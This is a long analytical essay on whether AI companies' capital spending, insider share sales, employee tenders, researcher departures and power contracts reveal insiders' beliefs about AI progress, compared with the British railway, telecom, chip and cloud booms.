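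### Microsoft's dropped leases

On February 21, 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen wrote that Microsoft had canceled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of data center capacity and let some preliminary agreements lapse. A month later they estimated that Microsoft had abandoned about two gigawatts of projects in six months. They thought it had done so mainly because it no longer wanted to supply as much new training capacity to OpenAI. Google and Meta had taken over some of the sites.

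Microsoft had shown other signs of caution. In January, Amy Hood told analysts that capex would grow more slowly in the fiscal year starting in July 2025 and that capacity should roughly match near-term demand by the end of June, according to Microsoft's transcript. Two days before TD Cowen's first note, Nadella told Dwarkesh Patel that he expected the industry to build too much and looked forward to leasing cheap capacity in 2027 and 2028.

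Microsoft's capex guidance did not reflect the dropped leases. Dafinchi's *MSFT (2025 - Q3)*, a summary of the April call, lists the company's forecast for the first half of 2025 as unchanged. Microsoft spent $45.6 billion in those two quarters, slightly more than the $45.2 billion implied by its January guidance. Directions on Microsoft (2025), from a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, reported that Microsoft was still on track to spend $80 billion on AI data centers that fiscal year.

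Nadella played down the lease reports on the April call, telling analysts that Microsoft had been adjusting its building and leasing plans for 10 to 15 years. "It's just that you all pay a lot more attention", he said, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q3 2025 Earnings*. Hood said data centers can have lead times of five to seven years. The sites Microsoft gave up would mostly have affected its spending in later years, so its capex for early 2025 could hardly have shown the change of plan.

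Microsoft soon needed more capacity than it had planned for. The date by which it expected to catch up with demand kept moving:

- In January 2025 it expected to catch up by the end of June.
- In April it expected some AI shortages to continue beyond June.
- In July it expected shortages to ease during the fiscal year that had just begun.
- In October Hood said, "We know we're behind."

Directions on Microsoft reported that by then Microsoft planned to increase its AI capacity by 80% within the fiscal year and nearly double its data center footprint in two years. Microsoft's capex for July to September was $34.9 billion, 75% more than a year earlier, and Hood now expected capex growth for the year to speed up instead of slowing down. A year later Microsoft still had more demand than it could supply. Late deliveries may explain part of the shortage, but the repeated changes to its spending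 plans suggest its managers also underestimated demand.

When Microsoft dropped the leases, it was the only time a well-informed company visibly pulled back. The decision probably did not mean that Microsoft expected AI progress to stall, and progress did not stall. If TD Cowen was right, the decision was mainly about how much Microsoft wanted to build for one customer, OpenAI. OpenAI then ordered the computing power from others, such as Oracle, so Microsoft's retreat had little effect on the industry's total spending.

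### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. Many users found it a smaller advance than they had expected from its name, and some commentators concluded that scaling had run out. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change the economy slowly even if models keep improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warned readers against adopting that view because of disappointment with GPT-5.

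Measurements showed steady progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model can complete half the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed METR's result for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous best model and 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's own o3, released less than four months earlier.

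Capex guidance rose in the months after GPT-5's disappointing release, as it had before. Alphabet raised its 2025 forecast from $75 billion to $85 billion in July and to $91-93 billion in October, so the release made no visible difference. Microsoft spent almost $35 billion from July to September. It had forecast at least $30 billion without giving an upper limit, so CIO Dive could describe the spending as in line with the forecast while Directions on Microsoft described it as higher than expected.

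New contracts are better evidence for this episode. OpenAI knew more about GPT-5 than anyone, and it announced most of the supplier agreements described earlier within three months of the model's release. In September, Microsoft also agreed to buy at least $17 billion of capacity from the cloud company Nebius. The companies had probably begun negotiating some of these deals before GPT-5's release in August, but they could still have walked away. OpenAI also had its own reasons to announce large numbers, as its reduced headline total in February 2026 suggested.

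### Guidance in 2026

In January 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend more than $640 billion that year, according to Fitzgerald's calculation, which uses an estimate for Microsoft. By July the planned total was $720-745 billion. In October it became $720-740 billion, because Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion while Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount. The midpoint fell by $2.5 billion, or about 0.3%.

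Microsoft's explanation, late deliveries by third parties, is plausible. The company counts finance leases as capex, so when a landlord finishes a building late, some of the spending moves into a later period. Microsoft had reported a similar delay in October 2024, and its capex still rose the following quarter. Chittum reports that in October 2026 Microsoft also forecast capex of more than $50 billion for that quarter, up from $45.2 billion the quarter before. A company losing faith in AI would be unlikely to plan an increase of over 10% in three months. If the explanation is right, most of the missing $5 billion should appear in Microsoft's spending in early 2027.

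Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than in 2026, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined capex is likely to reach $1 trillion that year. The companies have more time to reconsider their 2027 spending, so their guidance for that year is more relevant to their current beliefs than the 2026 guidance. But it is vague, and Alphabet could meet its guidance by spending either $250 billion or $350 billion.

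The closest thing to a plateau report in 2026 was *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which came out after the October guidance. It compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's tests with figures OpenAI and Google had published on how well their models handle real work inside the companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had measured and 41 times as long as Google's.

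This is evidence of slower progress on real work, not of a plateau, since OpenAI's own measure grew between June and October. It will also be a poor test of capital spending, because OpenAI and Google had collected at least some of the data before Alphabet gave its October guidance. A higher forecast in January would therefore not show how their executives reacted to the data.

### How far a rise should change an outsider's mind

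Suppose an outsider thinks insiders are equally likely to see continued progress or a plateau. Suppose also that companies raise their guidance 90% of the time when insiders see progress and 60% when they see a plateau. The second figure is high because companies may still have contracts to honor, customers to serve and competitors to match.

In 100 such cases, insiders would see progress in 50, and spending guidance would rise in 45 of those. They would see a plateau in the other 50, and guidance would rise in 30 of those. The chance that insiders see progress is therefore 45 out of 75, or 60%, when guidance rises, and 5 out of 25, or 20%, when it doesn't. A failure to rise would be much stronger evidence than a rise, but guidance has seldom failed to rise since 2024.

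The four rises are not independent evidence, because the January 2025 guidance followed both the Bloomberg report and DeepSeek's release, and companies often make several years of increases under one plan. If the rises were independent, they would take the estimate from 50% to 84%.

The result also depends on how much a company can still change its plans. The next table repeats the calculation with other made-up figures.

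| What the outsider observes | Chance of a rise if insiders see progress | Chance of a rise if they see a plateau | After a rise, 50% becomes | After no rise, 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance for a year that contracts have mostly fixed | 90% | 85% | 51% | 40% |
| The example above | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| New contracts and plans for later years | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |

Guidance for the current year usually belongs near the top row because companies order much of their equipment a year or more ahead, and after spending money on a site, it often makes sense for them to finish it. By the same reasoning, Microsoft's January 2025 forecast of slower growth was more informative than its unchanged budget for the next two quarters. The forecast was some evidence of what Microsoft's managers expected, even though they were wrong.

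Guidance may have become somewhat more informative since then. About half of Microsoft's cloud and AI spending in late 2024 went into buildings and other long-lived assets. By the third quarter of 2026, chips and other short-lived assets made up about three quarters of its capex. A company can delay buying servers more easily than it can stop building a data center, unless it has already promised to buy them.

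### What happened to AI

The companies that kept spending were right that AI would keep improving. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

Progress has been weaker on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models were "borderline above the bar" at this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

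METR has also seen some of the private information that this inference is about. It reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that AI abilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no strong diminishing returns.

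Insiders therefore know important things that outsiders don't. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it. Even if outsiders could infer insiders' beliefs perfectly from spending, they would find that insiders hold those beliefs with some doubt.

The outcome does not prove that the companies spent because they expected this progress. Microsoft and Alphabet mostly cited demand, and a company that was only copying its competitors would also have turned out right. The spending also helped produce the progress, since it paid for chips that labs used to build better models.

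### What insiders said also turned out to be informative

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, while almost everyone else was too cautious. What leaders predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months to happen. These results weaken the case for looking only at spending, which assumes that executives' predictions are too biased to be useful.

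Other groups made larger mistakes. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

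Specialists who followed the measurements closely also underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too low. METR's later figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, but it comes from a new and harder set of tasks.

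Todd's result fits the theory of cheap talk described earlier, in which listeners can learn from a biased speaker if they know roughly how much the speaker exaggerates. An investor who had tripled the leaders' timescales would have done better than one who ignored them. But eighteen months of fast progress is a limited test, because executives who always predict fast progress will look well informed whenever it happens, even if they have no special knowledge.

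Executives' statements would be stronger evidence if they changed with what the executives know. In late 2024, Alphabet's spending plans were a better guide to progress than Pichai's public statements. He became more cautious just as progress was speeding up, while the company was preparing a much larger budget.

Amodei, by contrast, sounded more confident about scaling than Anthropic's spending suggested. Days before the Bloomberg report, and after Anthropic's own large model had disappointed, he said he would bet on the scaling laws continuing but was not certain they would, according to NDTV. He turned out to be right. An outsider who looked only at Anthropic's purchases of computing power would have seen one of the industry's more cautious buyers.

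## Whether insiders' spending predicted outcomes in past booms

The companies that kept buying chips after 2024 have been right about AI's progress so far, but it is too early to know whether their investors will earn a return. Enough time has passed since the four earlier booms below to see what insiders spent, whether it was their own money, whether the technology advanced as they expected, and whether investors made a profit.

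The booms differed greatly in size. Railway construction came to 6.7% of British GDP in 1847. Wachter and Wachter put the late-1990s peak in telecom investment at about 1.5% of American GDP, and five hyperscalers' forecast capital spending for 2026 at 2.4%.

### British railways in the 1840s

Parliament approved 4,538 miles of new railway in 1846, more than Britain had in service at the time. Anyone proposing a line had to give Parliament a list of subscribers who had promised most of the money and paid a 10% deposit. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) uses these lists to identify who had taken the risk.

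Directors of existing railways supplied 15.3% of the capital. Promoters of new lines, where their names are known, supplied 18.5% of the capital for their own schemes. These insiders were risking their own money and could not easily escape the commitment, because subscribers who sold their certificates informally remained legally liable for later payments.

The directors tended to choose railways that did better in the long run than other investors' choices. The promoters' choices did worse. Campbell and Turner suggest that promoters may have had reasons other than profit to invest. An AI executive who backs the company's own data centers is more like a promoter than a director. Even a director with good judgment was mostly choosing among bad investments, since an index of railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849.

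The insiders were right that railways would transform transport but wrong about how soon the revenue would arrive. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) estimates that investors were implicitly counting on revenue of £60 million a year by about 1850, up from £6 million in 1845. Revenue was £15 million in 1852 and reached £109 million in 1905. The network eventually grew to about 24,000 miles, within the range that enthusiasts had expected it to reach by 1851.

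Railway promoters' cost forecasts were also too low. Odlyzko (2012) reports in *The Railway Mania* that they promised lines costing about £20,000 a mile and bringing in £2,000 a year, or 10% of the cost before running expenses. The new lines cost £30,000-40,000 a mile and mostly brought in £1,000-1,500 a year, or between 2.5% and 5% of the cost.

Construction spending also kept rising long after confidence had gone, so record spending was not a sign of confidence at the time. Share prices peaked in August 1845, but spending peaked in 1847, at about £44 million. Even in 1850, spending was higher than in any year before 1845, because owners would rather finish a line for a small return than abandon it for none.

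Historians disagree about why successful railways joined the expansion. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies might have done best if none had expanded, but each had to expand once others did. The paper estimates that the established railways would have faced more competition in 1850 if they had merged but built nothing. The companies most threatened by rivals also built the most.

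McCartney (2024), in *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*, replies that the established railways began the expansion themselves in 1843-1844, and calls it a major managerial failure. Companies that started the expansion cannot blame it entirely on their rivals. By one estimate, the York and North Midland railway's return in 1850 was 10.1% on its older lines and −0.3% on those from the boom. These returns alone do not settle the argument, since a line that loses money can still protect a profitable one. On either account, a company's decision to build was poor evidence that the new line would be profitable.

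### American telecom in the late 1990s

Capital spending by listed American telecom service companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002, according to Doms's *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*. The total length of fiber-optic routes grew from 143,000 miles in 1996 to 320,000 miles in 2000. Companies borrowed much of the money. Noam (2006) puts the industry's worldwide debt at over $1 trillion and the fall in its stock market value at $4 trillion.

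Executives and officials justified the construction by claiming that internet traffic was doubling about every 100 days. Traffic had grown about that fast for a while in 1995 and 1996. Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratory, pointed out in *Internet growth* that it roughly doubled each year after that. Over four years, doubling every 100 days would multiply traffic by about 25,000, while yearly doubling multiplies it by 16.

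Odlyzko (2010) recounts in *off-topic*, a message to a network engineers' mailing list, that a 1998 US Commerce Department paper attributed the claim about traffic growth to UUNET, which ran one of the largest internet networks. In a later message, Odlyzko (2010) explained that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, not traffic. People had taken the growth of one company's network as evidence that every company needed to build.

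Some insiders sold their own shares before the bust, while others held on. Gary Winnick, the founder of the fiber company Global Crossing, sold shares worth about $734 million, by press counts, before the company went bankrupt in January 2002. Bernard Ebbers, the head of UUNET's owner WorldCom, borrowed about $400 million from WorldCom to avoid selling his shares. WorldCom went bankrupt six months after Global Crossing.

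In hindsight, Gary Winnick's sales of Global Crossing stock seem to have been a better guide to the company's prospects than its spending on cables, though founders also sell shares to spread their risk. Bernard Ebbers' refusal to sell his WorldCom shares may not have reflected honest optimism, since a court later convicted him of accounting fraud.

Better transmission equipment made the glut worse, because companies could meet demand with far fewer fibers than they had laid. In 1996 the best equipment could send 20 gigabits per second through a single fiber, and by 2000 it could send 400. Combined with the longer routes, that increase would have raised potential capacity about 45-fold in four years, nearly three times as much as traffic grew.

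Estimates from 2001 and 2002 put the share of long-distance fiber in use below 5%. Later traffic used more of it, but nobody seems to have good figures for how much. Some of the fiber became outdated, and companies pulled newer fiber through spare pipes the original builders had laid.

Much of the benefit went to people who had not paid for the construction. In 2003 a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of the reorganized Global Crossing for $250 million. Investors had once valued the whole company at more than $40 billion.

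### Chip plants and Moore's law

Semiconductor manufacturing is the closest parallel to AI scaling, because companies spent more on each generation of chips, expecting a trend to continue. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he predicted that this would continue. In 1975 he revised the forecast to every two years. Chip makers planned around his forecast for decades, although no law of physics required the trend to hold.

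The most advanced chip plants cost over $1 billion each by the mid-1990s and around $20 billion by 2020. The cost doubles every four years, according to an industry rule of thumb. If the number of transistors on a chip quadruples over the same period and the plant makes as many chips as before, the plant cost per transistor still halves. This falling cost gave customers a reason to keep buying chips.

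Spending helped make the forecast come true. A chip maker cannot produce a new generation until other companies have developed the machines, materials and design software it needs. Suppose a new machine costs 60 to develop and its maker would earn 25 from each chip maker that adopts it. The machine is worth developing only if at least three chip makers will be ready to buy it, but they will prepare only if they expect it to arrive. Progress therefore stops if everyone waits, even though all of them could make money by preparing for the same date.

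From the 1990s until 2016, the chip industry published shared roadmaps of what each generation of chips would need and when. These gave suppliers and chip makers target dates. They also put pressure on each company, since falling behind the roadmap probably meant falling behind competitors. Doms notes that the roadmaps of the 1990s repeatedly proved too cautious, as the time between generations shrank from three years to two.

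Chip makers sometimes paid their suppliers to keep the trend going. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23% of ASML, a Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits onto chips, and helped fund its research. They wanted a new machine that used extreme ultraviolet light. It entered mass production around 2019, more than a decade later than the industry had hoped, and the most advanced chips now depend on it.

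Spending can help cause the outcome it seems to predict, which makes it harder to tell what insiders knew. Moore's law, for example, held partly because chip makers were all spending, so their spending in 1995 didn't necessarily reflect private evidence that it would hold. But spending couldn't overcome physical limits. Chip speeds had been rising by 4.6% a month in the late 1990s, but they almost stopped rising in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot, although companies kept fitting more transistors onto each chip.

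Most companies could not afford to keep building new plants. If a plant's cost doubles every four years, a company's revenue has to grow by 19% a year to keep pace. Suppose a company's revenue grows by only 10% a year, and a plant costs 20% of that revenue at the start. Twelve years later, a new plant would cost 51% of its annual revenue.

More than twenty companies made the most advanced logic chips in the early 2000s. By the end of 2018, only Intel, Samsung and TSMC were still trying. GlobalFoundries, owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund, stopped developing its next generation of chips in August 2018. It said it did so for financial, not technical, reasons. TSMC went on to produce that generation and several more.

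GlobalFoundries doubted that it could earn a return, not that chips would improve, so an outsider who took its decision as evidence that Moore's law was ending would have been wrong. Investors' results also varied widely. TSMC became one of the world's most valuable companies, while the memory makers Qimonda and Elpida went bankrupt.

AI companies have no shared roadmap of this kind, though Nvidia publishes its plans for future chips and hyperscalers publish capex guidance. Demand may also be harder to sustain. Each generation of chips made transistors cheaper, while each further cut in a language model's prediction error takes more computing power than the last. AI companies depend on cheaper chips and more efficient methods to offset this increase.

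### The cloud build-out of the 2010s

People who doubted cloud computing were wrong. When Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, *BusinessWeek* put the plan on its cover as a risky bet that Wall Street disliked. Two years later, Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, ridiculed the idea of cloud computing. The combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook then rose from about $7 billion in 2010 to about $70 billion in 2019. These totals include warehouses, offices and computing for the companies' own services.

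The money came mainly from the companies' existing businesses, so shareholders bore most of the risk, and they did well. Amazon first published separate results for its cloud division, AWS, in April 2015. It reported an operating profit of about $660 million for 2014 on revenue of $4.6 billion. By 2019 the profit had grown to $9.2 billion.

Cloud computing is the strongest of the four cases for inferring private information from spending. Before 2015, Amazon's executives knew how profitable AWS was, while outsiders could see only that Amazon kept building. But that private information was about paying customers. Cloud companies mostly rented out computing that already worked, and they could add capacity in stages as customers arrived. Their success is therefore evidence about the claims on demand and returns, but it provides little evidence about whether insiders can foresee technical progress.

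Cloud spending did not guarantee a profit. Hewlett-Packard closed its public cloud in January 2016, and Google's cloud division did not report a quarterly profit until 2023.

### Progress, use and profit

| | Whose money | Did the technology advance? | Did people use it? | Did investors profit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1840s | Directors' and other shareholders' | Yes | Yes, but revenue came decades late | Mostly not |
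| Telecom, late 1990s | Largely lenders' and shareholders' | Faster than traffic grew | Yes, but far more slowly than forecast | Mostly not |
| Chip plants | Mainly companies' own profits, with some state money | Yes for transistor counts, no for speed after the mid-2000s | Yes | A few companies did very well |
| Cloud, 2010s | Mainly companies' own profits | Needed little new technology | Yes, more than doubters expected | Yes at the leaders |

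Heavy spending predicted technical progress and eventual use better than it predicted profit. Delay explains much of the difference. Railway revenue did not pass £60 million until the mid-1870s, about 25 years late. At an interest rate of 5%, a pound received 25 years late is worth about 30 pence.

Competition explains much of the rest. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the remaining value went to consumers. If AI followed that average, AI companies would keep $37 billion of every $1 trillion in benefits. A few dominant companies might keep much more, as the leading cloud providers probably have.

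Society may benefit from a boom even when investors lose money. Morck, a finance professor at the University of Alberta, suggests that manias could make up for a chronic shortage of investment in innovation. But executives who expected their spending to benefit customers at shareholders' expense would have had trouble raising the money. The railway and telecom investors wanted a return, and their forecasts of that return were wrong.

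The statistical studies of investment and share returns described earlier point the same way on profit, and they cover far more companies.

### Why four famous booms cannot give a success rate

People remember these booms partly because the technologies became important, so a list of famous technology booms will make spending look like a good predictor of technical success even if it is a poor one.

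Nuclear power is a counterexample. American utilities ordered about 250 reactors, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s, and canceled roughly half of them. The utilities knew the electricity business well and had signed large contracts, but they misjudged both future costs and future demand. They had expected reactors to become cheaper as builders gained experience, and costs rose instead. Meta's spending on virtual worlds is a more recent counterexample.

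The selection can also hide profitable booms. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes Britain's earlier railway mania, in the 1830s, as wildly speculative and compares its size to about $2 trillion of investment in a modern economy. That mania still made money for investors. Harford reports that a third railway boom, in the 1860s, was a disaster for them, so only one of the three British booms turned out well.

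The success of the railways built in the 1830s probably made the losses of the 1840s worse. Critics had called the earlier boom a folly and share prices had fallen, but the railways then paid off, so investors in the 1840s had a recent reason to ignore critics. Hyperscalers' executives have a similar memory of the cloud, which could make them confident in AI even without strong evidence from unreleased models.

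Even four clear successes would be too few to establish a success rate. If only half of such booms succeeded, four independent ones would all succeed one time in 16. These booms were also not independent. Cloud companies filled their data centers with chips that Moore's law had made cheap, and reached their customers partly over fiber from the telecom boom.

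## Other things insiders do that may reveal their beliefs

Share sales by Global Crossing's founder were a better guide to the company's future than its spending on cables. AI insiders also make choices with their own wealth and careers. Like capex, these choices are informative only if someone who expected a plateau would have chosen differently.

### Executives who sell shares

Jensen Huang sold $713 million of Nvidia shares in 2024 and about $1 billion in 2025, all under prearranged plans, and had sold none in 2026 by mid-November, according to *Jensen Huang kan sälja aktier för miljarder* (Stenlund, 2026). Under such a plan, an American executive tells a broker when to sell, and the broker then sells without further instruction. Since 2023, executives and directors have had to wait at least 90 days between adopting a plan and the first sale, so each sale reflects a decision they made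 months earlier.

A share sale can look much worse than it was if you ignore the seller's trading plan. Nvidia's top lawyer sold $4.5 million of shares the day before the price fell 14%, but had signed the plan six months earlier (Ehsan 2026, *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Sold $4.5 Million of Nvidia Stock*). Mark Stevens, an Nvidia director, sold about $1 billion without a plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia board director cashed out $1 billion in stock*. Stevens could choose when to sell, so his sale could reflect more recent information, though not necessarily about AI.

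Huang still holds about 811 million shares. In *Jensen Huang holds $52.5 million less in Nvidia stock*, Gerut (2026) calculates that they were worth $123 billion on December 2. Huang's 2025 sales come to less than 1% of that. The pause in his sales in 2026 was not a useful signal either, since the share price fell 28% between mid-September and early December. Gerut also found 345,748 shares missing from Huang's direct holdings, with no explanation in the filings, but they are only 0.04% of his stake.

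The law makes sales even less informative. An executive who has seen bad results that would move the share price cannot legally trade until the company publishes them. Jeng, Metrick and Zeckhauser (2003) found that American insiders' purchases beat the market by more than 6% a year, while their sales did not reliably predict returns. People buy their employer's shares mainly because they expect a profit, but they sell for many reasons.

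Diversification is the main reason an insider might sell shares that they expect to rise. Suppose a researcher's entire wealth is $10 million of their employer's shares, and they think the shares have a 70% chance of doubling and a 30% chance of losing 90%. The expected gain is 43%. But if halving the researcher's wealth would hurt as much as doubling it would help, their best choice is to sell about 52% of the shares and keep the cash. If they thought the chance of doubling was 90%, it would be best to sell 10%, and at 50%, it would be best to sell 94%. The fraction sold depends on the researcher's belief, but to infer that belief from a sale, an outsider would also have to know the researcher's other savings and attitude to risk. Leland and Pyle's argument that a large retained stake shows confidence has the same limitation.

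### Employees who could have sold

Staff at private labs can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges it. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites an estimate that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold about $14 billion of shares in five years. Some needed the cash, because employees can owe tax on shares before they can sell any.

| Sale | Amount | Company valuation | Buyer |
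|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff, 2024 | $1.5 billion | $157 billion | SoftBank |
| OpenAI staff, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Outside investors |
| Anthropic staff, spring 2026 | Below the $5-6 billion buyers reportedly wanted | $350 billion | Outside investors |
| OpenAI staff, August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI |

OpenAI had authorized $10.3 billion of share sales in October 2025, and Newsio (2025) reported that staff sold only about two thirds of that. Employees needed at least two years at the company to sell, according to Fortune (2025). The sales figures are in dollars, so they don't show how many eligible employees kept all their shares.

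Anthropic's sale is more revealing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported the price in February, about two months before the sale took place. Many employees declined to sell, and within days of the sale closing Anthropic disclosed that its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Smalera (2026), whose employer runs a marketplace for private shares, estimates that the shares employees kept roughly tripled in value in a month.

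Employees probably knew something the buyers didn't, or at least felt surer of it. But their information was about demand, since they could see the business outgrowing a price set two months earlier. Some may also have expected a better price once Anthropic listed, as 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) notes.

The same article says OpenAI bought the August shares itself, whereas outsiders had been the buyers in earlier sales. A company that buys its own shares may think they are undervalued. But OpenAI also had to keep its researchers from leaving, and $7 billion was only about 6% of what it had raised in March.

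### When labs sell shares

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. It received about $91.6 billion from the listing before fees, and another $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven chip and cloud companies (Anthropic 2026). Google and AMD had already promised almost half of the private sale money in another form (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

Anthropic probably didn't need the money urgently. Mowshowitz calculated before the listing that it had raised $141 billion in its history and still had $131 billion. Even without revenue, that would have covered nearly twice the computing commitments due over the next twelve months. But the later commitments are far larger, and Amodei's worry about bankruptcy gives the company reason to raise money before it needs it.

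Managers who expected a plateau would also have wanted to sell shares while the price was high. Myers and Majluf's theory explains why investors should be suspicious of such a sale, but the suspicion applies to any company that raises money it could do without. The sale alone doesn't show which of the two motives the managers had.

The founders' share sales are weak evidence of what they believe. Each of the seven sold about $280 million of shares, and Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, suggests that they "saw the writing on the wall". The shares did fall below $83 within four trading sessions. But Dario Amodei sold only about 1.4% of his stake, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), and each founder still had about $19 billion in shares. Investors had ordered about six times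 as many shares as were on offer, so founders who thought the shares were fully valued could have tried to sell far more, although a very large sale might have scared buyers off.

One director, Chris Liddell, bought $5 million of shares at the listing price. Purchases are usually more informative than sales, but this one may have been partly for show.

OpenAI, by contrast, put off its listing until 2027. That could mean its managers expect a higher price later, but it could equally mean they did not want to publish their accounts yet. The Straits Times reported in November that OpenAI was still selling shares privately, at a $1.25 trillion valuation, and had completed the first $11 billion of the fundraising. The delay therefore shows a preference about where to sell and when to disclose, more than a refusal to sell at today's price.

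### Researchers' pay and departures

In 2025 Meta offered AI researchers sums that few employees had ever been paid. The New York Times reported that it offered Matt Deitke, then 24, about $250 million over four years after he turned down half as much. Meta's capex that year was $72 billion, so a researcher who made the equipment 1% more useful would have been worth $720 million. Pay on this scale follows from the capex, so treating it as separate evidence would count Meta's belief twice.

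High bids for AI talent fit more than one view of scaling. If adding chips were enough to improve models, a company would have less need of rare talent. A company disappointed with larger models might bid even more for someone with a new idea.

A researcher who turns down such an offer to stay at a lab gives up a lot of money, but may later change their mind. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines, a package that could have reached $1.5 billion over six years, a figure Meta disputed. Tulloch declined, but joined Meta a few months later.

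An employee's decision to stay is even less informative in 2026. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, plus 1.1 billion other share awards. At $83 a share, these holdings average about $45 million for each of some 5,300 employees, though they are very unevenly spread. The share price would have to fall by more than 96% before an option with the average exercise price became worthless. Even an employee who privately expected a plateau should probably stay if leaving meant forfeiting unvested awards.

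Leaving to try another method looks like a much clearer statement. Three prominent researchers have done it:

- Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said in late 2025 that an "age of research" was replacing the age of scaling.
- Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build models that learn how the physical world behaves.
- David Silver left Google DeepMind in early 2026 to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of human data.

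It is easy to overstate what insiders gave up by leaving to start new companies. Sutskever kept a financial interest in OpenAI, and investors valued his new company, Safe Superintelligence, at $32 billion within a year. A researcher who gives up $100 million of unvested shares for a tenth of a startup valued at $5 billion comes out ahead on average if the chance of realizing that value is more than 20%. Sutskever reportedly turned down an offer from Meta to buy Safe Superintelligence, which is better evidence of conviction than his departure from OpenAI.

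None of the three expected AI to stop improving, but they doubted that larger language models were the best route. LeCun had been saying so in public for years, so his departure revealed little that outsiders didn't know. Their companies have raised billions of dollars, some of which they will spend on chips.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would handle very powerful AI responsibly, and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. By refusing, he risked losing shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later let departing staff keep their shares. Someone who expected AI progress to plateau would have had much less reason to take that risk.

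### Contracts that outlast the chips

Several hyperscalers have signed electricity contracts that will run through three or more generations of servers.

| Buyer and seller | Nuclear plant | Capacity | Length | Start date when announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Constellation | Three Mile Island Unit 1, closed in 2019 | 835 megawatts | 20 years | 2028 |
| Google and NextEra | Duane Arnold, closed in 2020 | 615 megawatts | 25 years | 2029 |
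| Meta and Constellation | Clinton, still running | 1,121 megawatts | 20 years | 2027 |

These power commitments are long but not especially large. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that Microsoft would pay $110-115 per megawatt-hour. If the reactor runs 90% of the time, that is about $740 million a year, less than half a percent of Microsoft's expected capex for 2026. If AI disappointed and Microsoft resold the power at $50 per megawatt-hour, it would lose about $410 million a year.

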